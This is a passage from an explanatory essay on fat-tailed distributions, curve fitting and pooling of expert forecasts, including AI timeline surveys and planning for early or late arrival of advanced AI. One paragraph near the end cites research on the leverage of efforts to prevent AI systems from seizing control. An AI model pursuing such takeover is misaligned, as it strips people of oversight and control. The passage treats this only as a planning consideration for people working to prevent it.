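| 10,000 | 19.4 | 107 |
| 100,000 | 19.8 | 197 |

The mean settles down near 20. The standard deviation keeps growing, by a factor that approaches 1.8 for every tenfold increase in the cut-off.

Without a cut-off, the number of draws has a similar effect. The longest wait is typically around 1,000 years in a simulation of 1,000 draws and around 100,000 years in a simulation of a million. The sample variance is typically about ten times larger in the larger simulation. Repeating a simulation with the same number of draws can also change the variance about tenfold. In about one in ten runs of 1,000 draws, the longest wait exceeds 4,400 years, and that single draw adds nearly 20,000 to the variance.

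Cantelli's upper bounds don't protect against a wrong variance, because they are calculated from it. The first row of the table gives a mean of 14 years and a standard deviation of 21 years, which would put the chance of waiting 1,000 years or more at no more than 0.05%. The forecast behind those numbers puts it at 0.1%.

Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that most standard statistics rest on theorems designed for thin tails, and have to be adapted or abandoned when tails are fat. In the linear pool, for example, putting the printed 21 or 197 into the formula for the pooled variance gives a number that is an artifact of the software.

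### Overruns on real projects

We can check these arguments against completed projects by comparing the forecasts in their plans with the outcomes. The best data are about cost. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) draws on 5,392 IT projects finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies, and compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them.

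The typical project came in on budget, with a median ratio of actual to estimated cost of 1.0. The mean ratio was 1.8 and the standard deviation was 8.5. The worst overrun was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, a ratio of about 280. That one project accounts for 23% of the variance in the sample, much as a single long wait does in the simulations.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. In their fit, the chance that the ratio of cost to estimate exceeds x falls as x^(−1.3), so the ratio has a finite mean and an infinite variance. (They report the exponent of the density, which is 2.3.) About one in eight of these projects should therefore cost more than ten times their estimate. Their tests rejected a lognormal but not the power law.

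The exponent is uncertain because it depends on where the tail is taken to begin. A fit to all projects that ran over budget gave a tail exponent of 2.2, for which the variance would be finite. With cut-offs between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, the exponent fell below 1, for which the mean would be infinite. The data clearly rule out a Gaussian, but they don't establish which moments exist. Some of the extreme ratios may also come from tiny budgets.

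There is less evidence on delays than on cost overruns, and the two can differ, since a manager can spend ten times the budget by hiring more people and still finish on time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that schedule overruns also follow a power law among their projects with schedule data. They also describe an earlier study by Little of 106 software projects at one company. The projects took about twice as long as estimated on average, the worst overran by nearly 700%, and Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated duration were lognormal. Both results support a long right tail, but a power law has a heavier tail than a lognormal.

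Both probably also understate the tail of a forecast like C's. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects, which correspond to cases where the event never happens. Only 29 of the 367 firms they asked agreed to share data, and the researchers suspect the others perform worse. An IT project also starts with a plan for something people have built before, whereas C is forecasting something that has never happened before.

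### When thin tails are justified

Some events have a latest possible date. A satellite in a decaying orbit will fall within a few years, and a law with an expiry date will lapse or be renewed by that date. Davidson accepts that power-law priors are wrong when we know such a date, and recommends a uniform or Gaussian distribution instead.

Delays can also average out. If a project consists of 25 independent stages, each exponential with a mean of one year, the total has a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of only 5 years. The chance that it takes more than 50 years is about 1 in 30,000, compared with 14% for a single exponential stage with a mean of 25 years. But this requires that the forecaster knows the pace of each stage, because uncertainty about a pace shared by all 25 does not average out.

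One argument for thin tails assumes steady exponential growth. If an event happens when a quantity reaches 32 times its present size, and the quantity doubles every two years, the event is five doublings, or ten years, away. If the true requirement is four times larger or smaller, the date moves by only two doublings, to 14 years or 6. At a fixed growth rate, multiplying the requirement by a given factor adds a fixed number of years to the date, so a lognormal distribution for the requirement gives a Gaussian distribution for the date. For AI, the growing quantity would most naturally be computing power.

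A participant in the forum discussion argues that if the yearly chance of AGI is proportional to available computing power, the cumulative probability approaches 100% soon after it passes 50%. For example, if the yearly rate starts at 1% and doubles every two years, the cumulative probability reaches 50% at 9.3 years and 99% at 14.7 years. The Lomax forecast reaches 50% at 5.9 years but doesn't reach 99% until 205 years.

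Another participant replies that the growth rate is itself uncertain, so the forecast should be a mixture over many possible rates. If doubling took 20 years instead of two, the 99% date would move from 14.7 years to 82 years. Growth could also stop before the quantity is large enough, in which case the event might never happen. A forecast based on a steady trend should therefore have a thin tail only if the forecaster is nearly certain that the trend will last for the whole forecast period, which is easier to believe over ten years than over a hundred. Davidson similarly objects that Gaussian tails imply that, after 500 years of failed effort, we should be more confident than ever of success in the next year.

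The yearly chance can also rise at first and fall later. When Davidson modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the chance was very low in the early years, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After about 50 years, the model gave yearly chances within a factor of two of those from the simple version. The extra steps make early arrivals rare but don't remove late ones, because a long delay at any single step delays AGI.

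C could well hold a view like this. Suppose C thinks that the event needs 25 years of groundwork and then occurs at a constant but unknown rate, and gives the remaining wait a Lomax distribution with α = 8/3 and β = 25. The total time then has a mean of exactly 40 years and a standard deviation of exactly 30, so this forecast fits the table as well as the lognormal does. The chance that the event takes more than 100 years is 2.5%, compared with 4.4% under the lognormal. For more than 200 years, the chance is 0.4%, compared with 0.3%, and for more than 1,000 years it is about 400 times the lognormal's.

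## What has curve fitting done to real survey forecasts?

A lognormal, a truncated Gaussian and a delayed Lomax all fit C's mean and standard deviation equally well. Most surveys collect more than two numbers per person, often three to ten probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers before pooling them. Economists have done this with inflation forecasts for decades and can compare the results with actual inflation. Analysts of surveys about advanced AI use much the same methods but have no outcomes to check them against.

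### Inflation forecasts in bins

Every quarter, a few dozen economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters say how likely inflation is to fall in each of several ranges, called bins. In the late 1980s, the lowest bin was below 2%, the highest was 10% or more, and there were four bins of two percentage points each in between. The answers give each forecaster's cumulative distribution at the bin edges, but they don't show how the probability is spread inside a bin or how far it stretches in the open bins at either end.

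Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on inflation between 0% and 1%, 60% on 1% to 2%, and 20% on 2% to 3%. Four common assumptions give four different standard deviations:

| Assumption | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance of inflation above 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability spread evenly within each bin | 0.70 | 0 |
| All of it at the middle of each bin | 0.63 | 0 |
| A fitted normal (Gaussian) | 0.60 | 0.6% |
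| A fitted beta that ends at 0% and 3% | 0.55 | 0 |

All four assumptions reproduce the answers almost perfectly, but the largest variance is 1.6 times the smallest. Only the normal distribution gives any probability to inflation above 3%.

Giordani and Söderlind (2000), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, compared the midpoint method with fitted normals on the survey's answers from 1969 to 1999. They fitted each normal by minimising the squared differences between the stated bin probabilities and the curve's. The midpoint method gave a higher standard deviation throughout, and the gap was largest in the 1980s, when the bins were few and wide. They preferred the normal because most of the histograms looked roughly bell-shaped, so the probability inside a bin probably lies towards the side nearer the mean.

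Open bins are harder to deal with. In early 1985 the forecasters together put 60% on inflation below 4%, the lowest bin, which had no lower edge. Giordani and Söderlind dropped that year because the answers contained too little information about the mean or variance. If the forecasters had put 30% on inflation between 4% and 6% and the remaining 10% above 6%, a fitted normal would have had a mean of 3.5% and a probability of about 4% that prices would fall. Treating the open bin as if it ran from 2% to 4% would have given a mean of 4% and no chance of falling prices.

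Giordani and Söderlind's figures also suggest that fitting a curve can remove part of a pool's spread. Over the sample, individual uncertainty averaged 0.81 and disagreement averaged 0.66, for a total variance of 1.47. To limit the influence of a few extreme forecasters, they replaced these two measures with the median individual variance, which averaged 0.52, and a measure of disagreement based on the middle two thirds of the means, which averaged 0.35. The new total, 0.87, roughly matched the variance of a normal distribution fitted to the averaged histogram.

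So the fitted normal seems to have left out about two fifths of the pool's variance, mostly from forecasters who were unusually uncertain or far from the rest. One would expect this from least squares, because a 1% probability in a distant bin adds a lot to the variance, but ignoring it adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared errors. Some of those extreme answers may have been careless, and leaving those out was reasonable, but the same method would also leave out a well-informed dissenter's answer.

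The outcomes give some support to the fitted pool. The table shows how often inflation landed inside each band:

| Standard deviation used for the band | 95% band | 90% band | 80% band | 66% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted pool | 90% | 90% | 84% | 58% |
| Median forecaster | 84% | 81% | 68% | 35% |
| Disagreement among means only | 61% | 55% | 39% | 29% |

The pool did much better than the typical individual forecaster, whose bands were too narrow. But there were only 31 years of outcomes. About three of them fell outside the pool's 95% band, when one or two should have, and the difference could easily be chance. A band that should miss once in a hundred years would probably not have missed at all in 31, so we can't check whether a fitted curve has the right far tail, even with some of the best survey records in economics.

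### Beta curves and nonparametric estimates

A normal distribution is symmetric, so it can't represent the beliefs of a forecaster who sees a small risk of a recession and no matching chance of a boom. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, instead fitted generalised beta distributions, and triangular ones when a forecaster had used only one or two bins. A beta distribution can be skewed in either direction, but it assigns zero probability to anything beyond its two endpoints.

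Engelberg and colleagues focused mainly on the centre of each distribution. They found that most point predictions were close to it, and that when the two differed, forecasters tended to report a point more favourable to the economy than their own probabilities implied. This result depends little on the beta, because the bin in which the cumulative probability passes 50% must contain the median, whatever the curve looks like inside it. The bins do not limit the standard deviation in this way when an open bin contains probability.

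Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, report that before 1992, as many as 90% of respondents in some surveys put some probability on an open bin for inflation, and as many as 70% did so for output growth. After the bins changed, the figure averaged about 20%, with peaks of 40% or more. Some answers also don't fit any single-peaked curve. One forecaster, asked in 2019 about output growth in 2020, put some probability on a fall of 1% to 2%, none between −1% and 1%, and most of the rest on ordinary growth. The forecaster may have deliberately allowed for either a recession or ordinary growth with nothing in between, or may have left out small probabilities in the middle.

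Nearly all the answers are also round numbers, so a reported zero may stand for 1% or 2%. A fitted beta treats an outcome in that bin as impossible. Bassetti and colleagues built a model that allows for rounding. It assumes that each forecaster has an underlying curve, a mixture of two Gaussians, and reports a noisy version of its bin probabilities. The smaller a bin's probability under that curve, the more likely the forecaster is to report zero. The model also assumes that forecasters come in an unknown number of types, such as confident or skewed, and pools everyone's answers to estimate what each type looks like.

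This method is called nonparametric because the number of types can grow with the data, so the curves aren't restricted to one family. It also estimates the uncertainty in each fitted standard deviation, which the least-squares fits don't do. Bassetti and colleagues say this uncertainty is often large. But the responses still give no direct evidence about the shape within an open bin, so a forecaster's estimated tail must come from the Gaussian components and from similar forecasters' answers.

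They used the model on the survey's answers from 1982 to 2022 to check whether forecasters who report wide distributions make larger errors. They found no relationship for output growth nearly two years ahead, either across forecasters or over time, and a mild one for inflation. As the horizon shortened, reported uncertainty and actual errors came close to matching. Forecasters also tended to be overconfident at long horizons and underconfident at short ones. If professionals who forecast the economy every quarter can't tell how uncertain they should be about output growth two years ahead, we should put little trust in C's standard deviation of 30 years, and a better curve wouldn't make it more accurate.

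### Narrower bins, narrower forecasts

All these fits assume that a forecaster has a distribution in mind and sorts it into whatever bins the survey provides. *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) gives strong evidence against this. In 2014 the organisers halved the width of the inflation bins from 1 percentage point to 0.5, so a forecaster who had been using four bins should have needed about eight to cover the same range. The average number of bins used rose only from four to five. Five of the narrower bins cover 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4 before, so the measured uncertainty fell sharply.

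True uncertainty doesn't seem to have changed. The same forecasters gave probabilities for two other inflation measures whose bins had stayed the same, and their uncertainty about those was stable around 2014. Inflation itself did not become noticeably steadier either.

Giordani and Söderlind were already concerned about the wide bins of the 1980s. They merged the one-point bins of other years into two-point bins, refitted the normals, and found only a small effect. This test measures how much information wider bins lose, but not how respondents would have answered if they had been shown those bins. The 2014 change suggests that the effect on answers is much larger. Measured uncertainty also fell in 1992, when the organisers first halved the bin width, so part of the decline in uncertainty that Giordani and Söderlind reported for the 1990s may come from the change in the questionnaire.

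Knüppel and Pavlova list their study, and Lahiri and Sheng's work on disagreement, among those whose results depend on the bin widths. They warn that conclusions about whether forecasters are overconfident may often be spurious for the same reason. They propose a correction for the breaks and a different bin width for each forecast horizon. The bins shown to forecasters can affect the width of a rebuilt distribution more than the choice between a normal and a beta.

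### Three answers about advanced AI

The best-known survey of AI timelines is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For each milestone, half the respondents give the number of years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability that it will happen within three stated periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Neither format uses bins. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each set of three answers, then average the resulting probabilities at each date (a linear pool).

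The survey asks in two ways when human-level AI will arrive. One question asks when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asks when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The published medians from 2023 were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, by 13 years and 48 years. They say the questions differ because full automation also requires economic deployment. But the questionnaire told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, so most of the 69-year gap between the dates probably comes from the wording.

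Forecasts also depend on whether respondents give years or probabilities. Among those who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of automating all tasks was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer for 20 years was 30%. The gap was larger for occupations, where the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the median answer for 50 years was only 10%. Any single curve drawn from this survey averages over these differences.

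### A stated 90% becomes 99.98%

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested each step of the analysis of the 2023 answers. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly, but usually not all three. The respondents typed in numbers and never saw the fitted curves.

In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance that the event would happen within 150 years. The fitted gamma distribution raised this to 99.98%, almost eliminating the 10% chance of a longer wait. The odds went from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1 (the 99.98% is rounded down), an error by a factor of 777.

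The bad fits are only partly due to the gamma family. They also come from how the original analysts chose each curve, which was by minimising the squared error, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ is a stated probability and qᵢ is the fitted one. A fitted 60% for a stated 50% adds 0.01 to this sum. A fitted 99.98% for a stated 90% adds almost as much, and no overshoot from 90% can add more than 0.01. If a gamma can't match all three answers, the smallest sum therefore often comes from matching two and missing the third by a lot. In the bad fits that Adamczewski examined, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% point.

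He recommends the log loss instead:

−Σ[pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Under this rule, moving a probability from 50% to 60% adds about 0.02 to the loss, while moving it from 90% to 99.98% adds more than 0.5. Refitting the gammas this way removed the extreme errors. The two rules gave similar curves for most respondents, but squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents.

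He also tried curves that, unlike the gamma, pass through all three of the respondent's answers exactly. He developed the interpolation method himself and its full details are proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. Beyond the last answer, these curves also depend on an assumption, as the gamma does.

### Why the pooled curve hardly moved

The choice of curve made very little difference to the pooled forecast. Changing the loss function had hardly any effect, using exact-fit curves had barely more, and using other standard families such as the Weibull also changed little. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough.

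Averaging also limits the effect of any one bad fit. If fitting raises one respondent's probability for a given date from 90% to 99.98%, the average across 100 respondents rises by only 0.1 percentage points. If 15 of them have the same error, it rises by 1.5 points. That is minor if the pool should leave 20% of its probability beyond that date, but if it should leave only 2%, the error removes most of the tail.

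The same 15 errors would have a much larger effect if the forecasts were pooled using the geometric mean of odds, making the pooled odds 2.7 times too high. This rule, a close relative of the logarithmic pool, multiplies the odds of all n respondents together and takes the nth root. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the survey because at almost every date many of the fitted curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such value determines the result. Some respondents had also typed 0% or 100% themselves.

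To get round this, he tried replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones before pooling the odds. When he treated everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%, the result was roughly the same as the ordinary average. He thinks these limits show an extreme degree of distrust, since the survey had explicitly asked for 10% and 90% points. The similar results also help explain why the bad fits barely affected the ordinary average, since they mostly distorted probabilities outside that range.

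### Mean or median?

The pooling rule had a large effect. As well as averaging the probabilities at each date, Adamczewski tried taking their median. The table compares his preferred result with the two results from the earlier method:

| Question and method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations: gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
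| Both questions combined: exact-fit curves, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He gets 2110 rather than the published median of 2116 because his procedure differs slightly. The last row also combines the two questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the median. He made separate comparisons with the curves held fixed. For every milestone he plotted, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean at early dates and higher ones at late dates, which made it the more confident forecast.

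The answers about occupations show why. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted probabilities form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. For 2500, most respondents' fitted probabilities are near 100%, but a sizeable minority's are not. Those lower probabilities pull down the mean, so it doesn't reach 80% until more than 800 years after the survey, while the median stays close to the majority's probabilities.

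In the three-forecaster example with lognormal curves, the median pool is the same as B's curve at nearly every date. The chance of a wait of more than 100 years is 0.007% under the median pool, compared with 1.5% under the linear pool. If C's mean changed from 40 years to 400, the median pool would not change.

The same thing happens in the survey, even though it has many more people. In Adamczewski's combined results, a quarter of respondents gave at most a 25% chance by 2103. Those respondents alone would put about 19% of a linear pool's probability after that date, whereas the median pool would stay the same even if they all switched to "never".

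He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability at each date or the median date at each probability. With means, these are two different rules, the linear pool and quantile averaging, and the second is unusable here. Among respondents who gave years, these were the answers:

| Question | Median answer (years) | Mean answer (years) |
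|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of automating all tasks | 5 | 41 |
| 50% chance of automating all tasks | 20 | 1,310 |
| 90% chance of automating all tasks | 50 | 457,000 |
| 10% chance of automating all occupations | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% chance of automating all occupations | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance of automating all occupations | 100 | 1,010,000 |

One answer of a billion years among a thousand respondents adds a million years to the mean, so a mean of half a million years doesn't show that the typical AI researcher expects to wait that long. Some of the huge numbers may be typing errors or jokes. Others may come from people who think the event might never happen, because someone who puts more than 10% on "never" can't truthfully say when the chance will reach 90%.

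People who cite the survey also tend to leave out the longer tail. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, and seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the result for tasks, and none gave only the result for occupations. The sample is small, but it helps explain why 2047 is better known than 2843. He therefore prefers to combine the questions, though his own 80% date of 2103 leaves out most of the long wait in the occupations result.

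### Beyond the last answer

Different curves give nearly the same pool, which is reassuring for dates within the range of most respondents' answers but is little evidence about the far tail. No respondent gave a probability for a date more than 50 years ahead, or a year for any probability above 90%. The curves agree between the answers because they all have to pass near them. Beyond the last answer, a curve's shape depends on the family the analyst chose.

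Suppose someone answers the occupations question with the median probabilities, which are 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma and a lognormal distribution can both match the last two answers exactly, and both give about half a percent at 10 years, which most people would round to zero. The gamma reaches 50% after about 160 years and 80% after about 285, while the lognormal takes about 230 and 620 years. A respondent who had thought only 50 years ahead would have no view on which is right, and an analyst couldn't choose between them by how well they fit the answers.

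A respondent's 90% date constrains the fitted curve further, but it doesn't determine how the last 10% is spread. Suppose someone gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50, and that at year 50 the event, if it hasn't happened yet, has a 6% chance per year. If that yearly chance stays at 6%, the chance of a wait beyond 200 years is about 1 in 80,000. If it falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the tail is a power law and the chance is 1 in 640. Both curves fit all three answers exactly because they are identical for the first 50 years.

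A gamma distribution's tail eventually shrinks at a nearly constant rate, like an exponential's, so it can't represent a forecaster who thinks the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened yet keeps falling towards zero. The gamma's cumulative probability also approaches 100%, which leaves no probability that the event never happens. The pool of occupation forecasts still has a very long tail, because some of the individual gammas stretch over centuries. The 80% date of 2843 therefore reflects real disagreement, but the exact year depends on how the gamma extends answers that stopped at 50 years.

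### The doubling times in AI 2027

Most of the distortion so far has been in the right tail, but a dispute over *AI 2027* concerns the left tail. The forecast behind that scenario depended partly on the doubling time, the number of months AI systems take to double a measure of their ability. If the doubling time is very short, a system can go through many doublings almost at once, so the left tail of its distribution helps determine the chance of a very early arrival.

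The forecasters used lognormal distributions for the doubling times. A critic objected that a lognormal greatly exaggerates the chance of extremely fast doubling, compared with an inverse Gaussian of the same mean and variance. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to first reach a fixed level. It is also skewed to the right, but its density falls much faster than a lognormal's as the time approaches zero. One of the forecasters replied that the two curves looked very similar when plotted.

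They were looking at different parts of the model, which contained two doubling times. The first had a mean of 5.4 months and a standard deviation of 2.9. For that one, the chance of doubling in less than two months is 4.2% under the lognormal and 4.1% under the inverse Gaussian, so the curves do look alike. The second was much wider, with a 10% quantile of half a month and a 90% quantile of 18 months. Its mean is 8.0 months and its standard deviation 19.6. Here the two curves differ:

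| Chance that a doubling takes less than | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (3 days) | 0.75% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 months | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% |

The critic was right about the extreme left tail. The lognormal gives a doubling time of three days or less, fast enough for ten doublings in a month, about 22 times the probability that the inverse Gaussian does. But for cutoffs above roughly half a month, the inverse Gaussian gives the higher probability of a doubling time below the cutoff. Its median is 2.1 months, against 3.0 for the lognormal, so switching to it while keeping the mean and variance would make fast progress more likely overall.

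The critic later acknowledged that the 10% and 90% quantiles were nearly the same under both curves, and objected instead to the width of the distribution, which is the stronger argument. The coefficient of variation is about 2.5, far higher than for A, B or C, and a distribution that wide must put a lot of probability on very short doubling times to keep its mean at 8 months. A lognormal with the same mean and a coefficient of variation of 0.5 would have a median of 7.2 months and a 10% quantile of 3.9 months. Choosing between those widths requires evidence about how fast AI can improve, which neither family of curves provides.

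The means alone would also have misrepresented the model. From the first doubling time to the second, the mean rises from 5.4 months to 8.0, which looks like a slowdown, but the median falls from 4.7 months to 3.0 and the 10% quantile from 2.5 months to half a month.

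## When does the missing tail change a decision?

A distribution fitted to a mean and a variance can have the wrong tail and still lead to the right decision, depending on how the harm from being wrong grows as the wait gets longer.

### Choosing one date

Suppose a company must decide now when to open a new plant, which will have work only once the event has happened. The company loses $10,000 times the square of the gap, in years, between the opening and the event. If the plant opens in year d, the expected loss under the pool of A, B and C is

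$10,000 × (553 + (19 − d)²)

This is smallest at d = 19, where it is $5.53 million. Opening in year 10 would raise it to $6.34 million. Both figures hold for every set of curves that fits the table. Very long waits increase the loss only through the variance, which already includes them. The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls cases like this "tail irrelevance" because the planner can act as if the uncertain quantity were equal to its mean.

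Real losses rarely grow with the square of the error. If the plant opens too early, the company pays for idle years, and if it opens too late, it loses years of sales. If an idle year costs three times as much as a lost year of sales, the best opening date is the pool's 75% quantile, which depends on the distribution's shape. It is year 35 under the single Gaussian fitted to the pool and year 24 under three lognormals.

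### A project that needs 30 years

Now suppose the event is the arrival of a technology that will make railways obsolete. An investor can spend $10 million on a line that returns $40 million in today's money if the technology is more than 30 years away, and nothing otherwise. The line is worth building if the chance that the technology takes more than 30 years to arrive is above 25%.

| How the pool is rebuilt | Chance of more than 30 years | Expected profit |
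|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 32% | $2.8 million |
| Exponential with the same mean | 21% | −$1.8 million |
| Three lognormals | 19% | −$2.4 million |
| Two equally likely dates per forecaster | 17% | −$3.3 million |

The six numbers in the table for A, B and C are consistent with any probability from 3.3% to 39%, so they aren't enough to answer the question. Most of that range comes from C, whose probability for a wait of more than 30 years could be anywhere from 10% to almost 100%.

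The long-term project looks better under the Gaussian than under the lognormals, even though the Gaussian has a thinner tail. The Gaussian gives a higher chance of waiting past any date between about 6 and 52 years away, while the lognormals give a higher chance of waiting past later dates. An analyst who corrects a missing tail should therefore expect the chance of waiting past some moderately late dates to fall.

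At 100 years the difference is much larger. If an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if the event takes more than a century, the expected payout is about $290,000 under the Gaussian and $14.7 million under the lognormals. The highest expected payout consistent with the six numbers is about $70 million. An insurer who charged $1 million for the policy would expect a profit under the Gaussian and a loss of about $13.7 million under the lognormals.

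### When years pass without the event

The shape also determines how a forecast should change as the wait continues. To update on the fact that nothing has happened by year t, we discard the probability before t and rescale the rest. The table gives the average further wait, using the Lomax distribution with α = 1.5 and β = 10 that describes an unknown yearly chance:

| Years passed | Pooled Gaussian | Exponential, mean 19 | Three lognormals | Lomax |
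|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 19 | 25 | 60 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 19 | 30 | 140 |
| 100 | 6 | 19 | 36 | 220 |

For the Lomax, the expected further wait after t years is (β + t)/(α − 1), or 2 × (10 + t) years here, so each year of waiting adds two years to it. Under the Gaussian, the expected further wait keeps shrinking. After 60 years without the event, someone using the Gaussian might renew a ten-year lease on a temporary building, while someone using the Lomax would consider buying a permanent one.

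The Lomax averages are high partly because of a few extremely long waits, but the medians differ too. After 60 years without the event, it has a 50% chance of happening within the next 7 years under the Gaussian and within the next 41 under the Lomax.

Each row assumes that the planner has learned only that the event hasn't happened. In practice, 60 years would bring a lot of other evidence. If researchers had solved nine of ten known obstacles, the expected wait could reasonably fall, whatever the shape of the original curve. But a heavy-tailed forecast already implies that the expected further wait will grow if a decade passes without the event, so a forecaster who then expects a longer wait isn't making excuses for a failed prediction.

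### Planning for early and late arrivals

Ord's essay for Forethought applies similar reasoning to plans for advanced AI. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, advanced AI has a 35% chance of arriving during the next US presidential term, 28% during the current one, and 24% after January 2037. Ord thinks it would be a mistake to plan only for the next term, even though it is the most likely, because such a plan would not protect against an early arrival or use the extra time if AI came late.

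A Gaussian with Kokotajlo's median and 10% quantile would put only about 0.2% of the probability after January 2037, compared with 24% in his forecast. He has since moved his dates earlier, so the 24% is probably lower now, but a planner using that Gaussian in early 2026 would have ignored almost a quarter of his probability.

Ord gives two reasons to plan separately for AI arriving late. One is that the world will have changed. By 2035, he suggests, today's leading AI companies may have been overtaken, US export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Plans that depend on particular companies or officials are therefore less useful if AI comes late.

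The other reason is that slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, have time to produce results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, with its median in 2030, the book would keep at most half its value. It may still be the best choice, because someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

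Ord also recommends that governments, academics and civil society give early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction.

A commenter on the Forethought essay disagrees with him on that last point, giving a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter also argues that work aimed at early dates does more good, because less will have changed by then, the danger is greater, and few others are working on it. Much of that work will still be useful if AI comes late, whereas work designed for late dates tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

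Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, weights each possible arrival date for AI by its probability times its leverage, meaning the good that a given effort can do if AI arrives then. For efforts to prevent AI systems from seizing control, leverage is the reduction in risk times the value of the future being protected. The note estimates that this value is 30–50% higher if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely in the early case. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

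According to the note, experienced researchers who can start at once plausibly meet that condition, but funders may not, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. It concludes overall that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, and efforts to improve the future in other ways if it takes more than 10. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early dates has special advantages but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

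The choice of curve can easily matter more than the disagreement about leverage. If work on the current presidential term did twice as much good as work on arrivals after January 2037, Kokotajlo's probabilities of 28% and 24% for those periods would give weights of 56 to 24. If the Gaussian's 0.2% replaced the 24%, work on the later arrivals would need to do more than a hundred times as much good as work on the current term to get the same weight.

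### The next two years

Giving early dates extra weight is useful only if we have a probability to multiply by that weight, and a Gaussian can distort that probability too. The pooled Gaussian for A, B and C puts 23% of its probability before year two, but 21 percentage points of that fall before today. The period from today to year two gets 2.5%, or 3.2% if we discard the past and rescale.

Suppose that emergency precautions cost $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if the event happened within two years. They are worth buying if the chance is above 5%, so the decision depends on what the analyst does with the impossible dates. Other curves fall on both sides of that threshold, with three lognormals giving 3.0% and three truncated Gaussians giving almost 10%. The Gaussian's rescaled figure is close to the lognormals' only by coincidence. The means and variances allow any chance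 from zero to 42%, so someone deciding about the next two years needs to ask the forecasters about that period.

### Losses that outgrow the tail

In the examples so far, the stakes are limited, so a sufficiently small tail probability can't matter much. It can if the loss keeps growing. Suppose a borrower owes $1 million, and the debt grows continuously at 5% a year until the event happens. The expected repayment is about $5 million under the pooled Gaussian, but infinite under the three lognormals, because their tail probability eventually shrinks more slowly than the debt grows.

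A contract could stop the growth after a fixed number of years, but the expected repayment would then depend on that number. With the lognormals, it is about $7 million if growth stops after 100 years, just under $50 million after 200, and more than $200 million trillion after 1,000. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance. He compares it to a rule on how far from a fault line people may build. Usually the safe distance levels off as planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes. Under strong tail dominance, it would keep rising, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and so on, so there would be no best distance.

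Martin Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate policy may have this problem. The tail in his paper is of loss sizes rather than waiting times, but the mathematics is nearly the same as for the debt.

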